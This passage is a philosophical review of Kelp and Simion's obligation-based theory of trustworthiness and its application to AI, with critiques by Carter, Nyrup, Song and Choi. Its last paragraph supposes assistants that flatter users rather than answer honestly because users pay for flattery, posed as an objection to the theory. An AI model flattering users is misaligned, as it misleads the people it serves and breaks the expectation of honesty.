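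Hawley based trustworthiness on commitment instead of goodwill. Suppose a man always brings too much lunch to work because he is bad at judging quantities, and a colleague eats what is left. The colleague relies on him but has no right to feel betrayed if one day there is nothing left over. She would have that right if they had agreed to eat together and he didn't bring what he had told her he would. For Hawley, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments, whatever her motives, so she must be careful about what she takes on and diligent in carrying it out. Someone can therefore be trustworthy partly by committing herself to very little, though Hawley points out that jobs and relationships often commit people to taking on further commitments.

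Kelp and Simion drop goodwill, as Hawley does, but put obligations in the place of commitments. They developed the view in "What Is Trustworthiness?" (2023), and Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, restate it in three steps:

- Someone is *maximally trustworthy* to do a certain thing if and only if she has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it.
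- Her *degree* of trustworthiness to do it depends on her distance from that maximum: the closer she comes, the more trustworthy she is.
- The sentence "She is trustworthy" is true *outright* in a context if and only if she comes close enough to the maximum, across the relevant things, to pass a threshold that the context sets.

The threshold has two dimensions. Breadth concerns which obligations matter, and depth concerns how strong the disposition to fulfil each of them has to be. The sentence "George is a trustworthy babysitter" uses "trustworthy" attributively, because it describes George in a role. The role supplies a list of obligations, such as watching the children and feeding them, and the speakers' practical interests narrow the list down. If George watches the children closely but often forgets their meals, parents who need him for an hour after lunch can truly call him a trustworthy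 babysitter, but parents who are going away for the weekend can't. If a child has a dangerous allergy, the threshold for depth also rises, and being careful about food most of the time isn't enough.

"George is trustworthy" names no role, so it is a predicative use, and only the speakers' interests determine which obligations count. His employer may be thinking about money and a friend about secrets, so one could truly say that George is trustworthy while the other truly denies it. Simion and Kelp also allow for more than one way of being trustworthy, because a context may supply several sets of obligations. George then needs to do well enough on every obligation in at least one set.

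On this account, trustworthiness differs from mere reliability because it requires obligations. Someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer, but not a trustworthy one, because she has no obligation to buy it. A follower of Baier might object that the account leaves out motives. Suppose George watches the children only because the parents have put up cameras. He fulfils his obligations every time, but few parents would call him trustworthy if they knew why. Kelp and Simion can reply that his disposition to fulfil his obligations is weaker than it looks, because he would stop watching the children if the cameras broke. This answers the objection in George's case, but someone whose fear of punishment never went away could still be maximally trustworthy on their account. Baier would say that people can only rely on such a person, not trust them.

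Kelp and Simion begin with trustworthiness to do particular things and use it to explain trustworthiness in general. Most philosophers explain trust in the same order, starting with trusting someone to do something. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind. This is less of a problem for Kelp and Simion, because they are defining what makes the mother trustworthy, and she can have obligations that the infant doesn't know about.

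Their definition closely follows Kelp's (2015) definition of understanding. *Understanding Phenomena* also describes a maximum, measures degrees of understanding by distance from it, and lets context set the threshold for saying outright that someone understands. The wording of the middle step is nearly the same. Kelp started from the maximum because he thought philosophers who began with the minimum had set it too high, for instance by requiring everyone who understands something to know an explanation of it. The same method lets Kelp and Simion explain how one person can be more trustworthy than another without first deciding how dependable someone must be to count as trustworthy.

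The two definitions differ in how the threshold works. For understanding, a task such as the school exam on Napoleon's life sets the threshold. Kelp mentioned breadth and depth of understanding only in a footnote and declined to work them out, but eight years later breadth and depth had become central to the theory of trustworthiness.

### Information and concepts

In "What Is Information?" (2025), Kelp and Simion use knowledge to explain information. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a signal carries the information that something is the case if it has the disposition to generate knowledge of it in some agent, so that any agent of that kind who receives the signal is in a position to know it. This is very close to their definition of a good assertion. They argue that their account of information works much better than theories based on probability. The lottery ticket may illustrate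 one reason why. If nobody can know from the odds alone that the ticket will lose, then on their account the odds don't carry that information, however likely the loss is.

They have also used the idea of functions in their work on conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of the concepts people think with. In "Conceptual Innovation, Function First", which first appeared in 2019, Kelp and Simion argued that people can change concepts on purpose, which many philosophers doubt, and that doing so is not especially hard. Simion and Kelp (2026), in *Knowledge and Conceptual Engineering*, extend this into a theory, based on what concepts are for, that covers when people may revise concepts and when they have a duty to. The book's last part is about politics, with chapters on concepts of social kinds, conceptual disinformation, and hermeneutical injustice, which people suffer when they lack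 the concepts to make sense of their own experience.

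## When is an AI trustworthy, according to Kelp and Simion?

In their 2023 article on AI, Simion and Kelp argue that an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its functions. They think a heart is subject to norms just because it has a function. If the same is true of machines, then machines can have obligations too, and anything with obligations can be more or less trustworthy.

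The article is a small part of Kelp's work. Only two of the 88 items on his July 2026 University of Glasgow publication list have AI in the title, this article and the replies to its critics. None of the titles on the list concerns AI risk, superintelligence or the regulation of AI. His stated research interests include trust and trustworthiness but not AI. The list also includes a 2025 submission to the UK Parliament, by several authors, about disinformation and distrust of experts.

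### Why lists are not enough

Governments, companies and researchers have published many lists of what makes AI trustworthy. One, by a European Commission expert group, has seven requirements covering human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. Simion and Kelp object that a list like this gives no reason why any item belongs on it. If explainability is on the list and transparency isn't, a reader can't tell whether that is a mistake. A list that fits familiar systems may also not fit an unusual one. They also object that the lists don't distinguish trust from reliance, so a system might have every property on the list and be merely reliable.

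Lists of requirements for trustworthy AI are still common. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, merges several of them into eight groups. It does start from the general idea that trustworthiness concerns whether people are justified in relying on an AI for its intended use, but this treats trust as a kind of reliance.

Philosophers do distinguish the two, but their theories fit people better than machines. Annette Baier's theory requires goodwill, and Nancy Potter's requires a virtuous character. Yet people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and learning that it has no will or character would not settle the question.

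Katherine Hawley's view, on which a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments, looks more promising because it doesn't depend on motives. An AI can't promise anything, but perhaps its designers' intentions commit it to working in a certain way. Simion and Kelp test this idea on an AI for diagnosing cancer whose designers built it so that it can't recognise the simplest tumours. It works as they intended, so it has no unfulfilled commitments. On this version of Hawley's view, it is as trustworthy as a normal diagnostic AI, which is plainly wrong.

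Hawley thinks that roles bring further commitments, so one could say that any cancer-diagnosing AI has a commitment to recognise simple tumours, whatever its designers wanted. But if an AI's commitments come from its design, this one would have to come from a design for cancer-diagnosing AIs in general, and no such design exists because only individual products have designs.

### Obligations from functions

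Simion and Kelp's solution is to consider the history of a kind of artefact as well as its design. An artefact's design function is what its designer intended it to do, even if it never does it. Artefacts can also have etiological functions, which come from the history of their kind. A knife has the design function of cutting because its maker meant it to cut, and the etiological function of cutting because of what earlier knives did for people.

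Kelp and Simion define trustworthiness for AIs as they do for people, except that an AI's obligations come from the norms of its design functions, its etiological functions or both. If the two conflict, the etiological norms override the design norms.

This gives the right result for the AI that misses simple tumours. It meets its design norms, but cancer-diagnosing AIs continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so it also has an etiological obligation to recognise them. It fails to meet that obligation, which makes it less trustworthy than a normal rival.

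The rule about conflicts needs more support than it gets. Simion and Kelp say that reliably fulfilling its function is what matters most in a functional item, and that designers tend to adopt whatever has proved to work. The second point is about what designers usually do, which doesn't show that etiological norms should take precedence. The rule also doesn't resolve the case of the first AI anyone builds for a new task. Such a system has no history, so if its designers build it badly on purpose, it still meets all its obligations.

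It is also hard to decide what kind of thing an AI is. The philosopher Rune Nyrup, one of the article's critics, notes that a dull knife is a bad knife but might be a good theatre prop. Likewise, an AI that misses simple tumours might be a good detector of rare ones. The history of cancer-diagnosing AIs does not settle which kind people have in mind, though the context of a conversation may often do so.

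Simion and Kelp use their account to explain the lists. They write that AIs should be safe, just and beneficent "insofar as" this is part of functioning properly, and that different AIs need different properties. A system that scores people's creditworthiness plausibly has to be explainable, because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system need not be very explainable to patients, because explanations are meant to produce understanding, and a lay person would understand little of complicated diagnostics however much anyone explained.

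Neither example fits easily with the rest of their work. On their theory, applicants' needs matter only if meeting them is a design function of credit-scoring systems or helps explain why those systems still exist. Lenders presumably keep the systems because they predict who will repay, which they can do without explaining anything. As for patients, Kelp's account of understanding allows for degrees and measures them against a task, so a patient who could never pass a pathology exam may still understand enough to choose between surgery and waiting. Nyrup makes the related point that part of the purpose of diagnosis is to let patients make informed decisions. He thinks doctors can usually do the explaining, but the AI has an obligation to explain if doctors come to depend on it so much that they no longer understand the case themselves.

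### The recommender and the gang member

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, grants that the account works for diagnostic AIs, whose function is to represent the world accurately, for instance by identifying tumours in images. But most AIs lack this representational function. Google DeepMind optimised AlphaCode to write useful code, and YouTube optimised its recommender system to keep people watching. In early 2023 Carter put ChatGPT in the same group, arguing that OpenAI had optimised it for fluent conversation even when this made it less accurate. His argument does not depend on this judgement about an early chatbot.

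Carter poses a dilemma about which functions create obligations that matter for trustworthiness. If only representational functions do, AlphaCode can't be trustworthy, however good its code is. If all functions do, YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it always does what keeps people watching, even if that means showing them conspiracy theories. Carter considers this second result unacceptable.

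Kelp and Simion choose the second option in *Trustworthy AI* (2024), their replies in the journal's 2025 volume. They accept that the recommender may be maximally trustworthy for keeping people watching, but say it is not trustworthy for preventing conspiracy theories, because preventing them is not one of its functions. If someone asks whether it is trustworthy without naming a task, they take the question to be about its trustworthiness as a recommender. They compare it to a gang member whose boss orders a killing. His disposition to carry it out swiftly makes him a more trustworthy gang member, however abhorrent the killing is.

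This comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the gang member has moral obligations and, on Kelp and Simion's account, the recommender has none. People can call him a trustworthy gang member and still truly deny that he is trustworthy, if they care about the moral obligations he doesn't meet. A parent who worries about what the recommender shows her son can say that it isn't trustworthy about the truth, but only in the sense that, like a bicycle, it has no obligations concerning the truth.

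Nyrup makes the same objection and adds a case about credit scoring. A system may reach its best overall accuracy by modelling most applicants very well and treating a small minority as noise. This can happen even if the data are accurate and representative, and sometimes any gain in accuracy for the minority would reduce accuracy overall. Lenders keep using the system because it is accurate overall. It therefore fulfils its function, and on Simion and Kelp's account it is trustworthy despite its bias. Nyrup thinks they can't simply accept this, since cases like these are why people call for trustworthy AI.

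He also argues that they can't avoid the problem by counting fairness among the functions of such systems. Some designers don't intend their systems to be fair, and where they do, the results can be perverse. Suppose one recommender's designers want it to reduce political polarisation and it does so only slightly, while another's designers want only engagement and get it. The first recommender fails at one of its functions, so the second, which fails at none, counts as more trustworthy. Fairness might instead be an etiological function if people are more willing to accept fair systems, but Nyrup doubts that this explains why the systems exist. It would also be circular to explain trustworthiness by whatever makes people trust a system.

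Nyrup agrees that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, but gives a different account of AIs' obligations. AIs take part in social practices, such as medical diagnosis, where they do work that people used to do. He proposes that an AI's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in the practice, allowing for how the practice changes when the AI joins it. Roughly, these are the norms that would best help the practice achieve its social function. He recognises that some practices serve unjust ends, and suggests defining social practices as ones that benefit everyone or let people hold each other accountable.

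Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender's social function is to recommend watchable content, which it may do perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. If Nyrup builds benefit or accountability into the definition, the recommender may not belong to a social practice. They also consider the argument that AIs are subject to moral norms because they play human-like roles, but object that the same would then be true of the machines that replaced factory workers. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use the recommender, and whether they should modify it, but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

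They are right that Nyrup's proposal is unfinished. But their description of the practice is too narrow, since newspaper editors and librarians also recommend things to people, and nobody thinks their only job is to hold an audience. The factory example isn't decisive either, because it seems natural to call a robot arm untrustworthy if it sometimes hits the people working beside it, even if it never damages a product.

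The credit scorer, which Kelp and Simion never mention in their replies, causes more trouble for them than the recommender does. In 2023 they offered to explain why properties such as safety and justice so often appear on lists. They can often explain safety, because people would soon stop buying self-driving cars that crashed. But if moral norms have no bearing on trustworthiness, justice belongs on the list only where injustice would stop a system from doing its job, and the biased scorer does its job well. Kelp and Simion haven't contradicted themselves, since the words "insofar as" already allowed for this, but they have explained much less of the lists than they seemed to promise. Policymakers mostly require fairness because unfairness is wrong, and Kelp and Simion would have to say that this reason has nothing to do with trustworthiness.

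### Can an AI betray anyone?

Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that nothing can be trustworthy without goodwill. She thinks people should direct their trust at whole networks, which include an AI and the designers, companies and institutions around it. A network deserves trust if the technology is reliable and the people involved are trustworthy. According to Kelp and Simion, she also objects that anyone who trusts can be betrayed, so their account has the unwelcome consequence that AIs can betray us.

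They answer that this may not be so unwelcome. Nobody is entitled to expect lunch from the colleague in Hawley's example, but people are entitled to expect an AI to work as it should, so perhaps it can betray them. They add that people ordinarily say they trust a new car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. In a footnote, they cite the American motto "In God we trust", since believers can trust God without thinking that God might betray them.

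The footnote is the best of these replies because it breaks the link between trust and betrayal without implying that machines can betray anyone. The first reply would also imply that a failing heart can betray its owner. Ordinary talk about cars could support either side. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) treat such talk as figurative and say that people only rely on cars.

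Kelp and Simion also argue on practical grounds that a good theory should allow that trusting AI can be rational. Some AIs now diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust them will be worse off. This is a reason to want people to use good diagnostic systems, but hardly a reason to think that using them amounts to trust.

Kelp and Simion object to Song's own view on the grounds that a network may be racist or sexist as a whole even if everyone in it has goodwill and all its technology is reliable. Her view implies that people should trust such a network, which Kelp and Simion say is the wrong result. The objection is fair, but it is in tension with their reply to Carter and Nyrup. If injustice can make it wrong to trust a network, it is hard to see why a credit scorer's injustice has no bearing on whether it is worthy of trust.

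Later writers have not settled the matter. *Beyond the algorithm*, an article on network accounts, agrees with Kelp and Simion that goodwill increases trustworthiness but isn't necessary for it. Durán and Pozzi don't cite Kelp or Simion, but they describe a view of Philip Nickel's that lies between Kelp and Simion's view and Song's. According to Nickel, a doctor who lets an AI answer some questions for her expects it to function as it ought to, but its developers are morally obliged to make sure that it does. Durán and Pozzi wonder whether this is trust in the AI or just trust in the developers, who can't always foresee what a system that learns will do.

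### Do functions create obligations?

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi asks why having a function should create an obligation. He imagines that a bioengineer creates a woman whose mind makes her devote her life to navigating vehicles, and that she survives because she is good at it. She has the equivalent of both a design function and an etiological function, but she has no obligation to navigate. Choi sees no reason why the AI in a satellite navigation device should be different.

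Kelp and Simion reply that functional items don't have to fulfil their functions in all circumstances. A navigation device that nobody installs violates no obligation, because it ought to guide drivers only when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. This is true, but it doesn't answer Choi, whose navigator could be functioning normally in a normal car and still be free to stop navigating.

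Carter suggests a better answer. Someone who denies that AIs can have this kind of obligation must deny either that AIs have functions or that functions create norms. The second is hard to deny, because a heart clearly should pump blood. In the same sense, the navigator should, as a navigator, navigate well, even though she has no duty to do so. The drawback is that "obligation" then has two meanings. A babysitter who forgets a child's lunch has wronged someone, while a heart that skips a beat has only worked badly. If an AI's obligations are like the heart's, critics such as Song can say that a trustworthy AI is just one that reliably works properly.

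Choi's other objection is about doing more than duty requires. Suppose one device has an obligation to navigate and another has none, but both are equally strongly disposed to do it. Choi thinks the second is at least as trustworthy as the first, and perhaps more so. Kelp and Simion reply that many philosophers think good deeds that seem optional are actually obligations, though perhaps ones that people have an excuse for not meeting. If a good deed is optional, Kelp and Simion think it makes no difference to trustworthiness. For example, if two nurseries are alike except that one gives the children a sticker every week, parents may prefer that nursery, but it isn't more trustworthy. If one serves more fruit, it may be more trustworthy, because moral and social norms require nurseries to feed children well.

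The sticker example is convincing. But the point about hidden obligations can't apply to Choi's second device, because Kelp and Simion derive an AI's obligations from its functions, and navigating isn't one of this device's functions. They would do better to call it reliable, like the customer who buys coffee at the same shop every morning. The fruit raises the question about moral norms again. Nurseries consist of people, who have moral obligations, so Kelp and Simion can treat them differently from AIs. But suppose the nursery lets an AI plan its menus, and the AI's only function is to keep costs down. If the meals get worse, the nursery becomes less trustworthy, but the AI does not.

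### Assistants with no single job

Choi also imagines an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can carry out many different tasks, which acquires new functions by interacting with its surroundings. Nobody designed it for these functions and they have no history, so on Simion and Kelp's account they create no obligations. Something similar may happen when a person gives a general-purpose assistant a job that nobody planned for.

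According to *Virtues for AI*, Carter and Nyrup object that functions are too narrow to make an AI trustworthy in general. Kelp and Simion could reply that an assistant has one very broad function, to help with whatever its users ask within the limits its designers set. Or they could judge it task by task, as they judge George the babysitter. An assistant might then be trustworthy for translating a tourist's menu but not a lawyer's contract. Judging by task matches how people talk about assistants, but it makes an assistant's obligations depend on which uses its designers intended or which have helped to keep assistants in existence. An assistant that does an unplanned and rare task badly has then broken no obligation specific to that task.

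The rule that etiological norms override design norms causes a worse problem. Suppose developers design an assistant to give honest answers, but users enjoy flattery and keep paying for assistants that flatter them. By Kelp's reasoning about espresso, assistants could acquire the function of flattering people, and an assistant that flattered its users would be more trustworthy than one that answered honestly as its designers intended. Kelp and Simion might reply that assistants also continue to exist because their answers, like assertions, give people knowledge. But then two etiological functions would conflict, and their rule doesn't rank etiological norms against each other.
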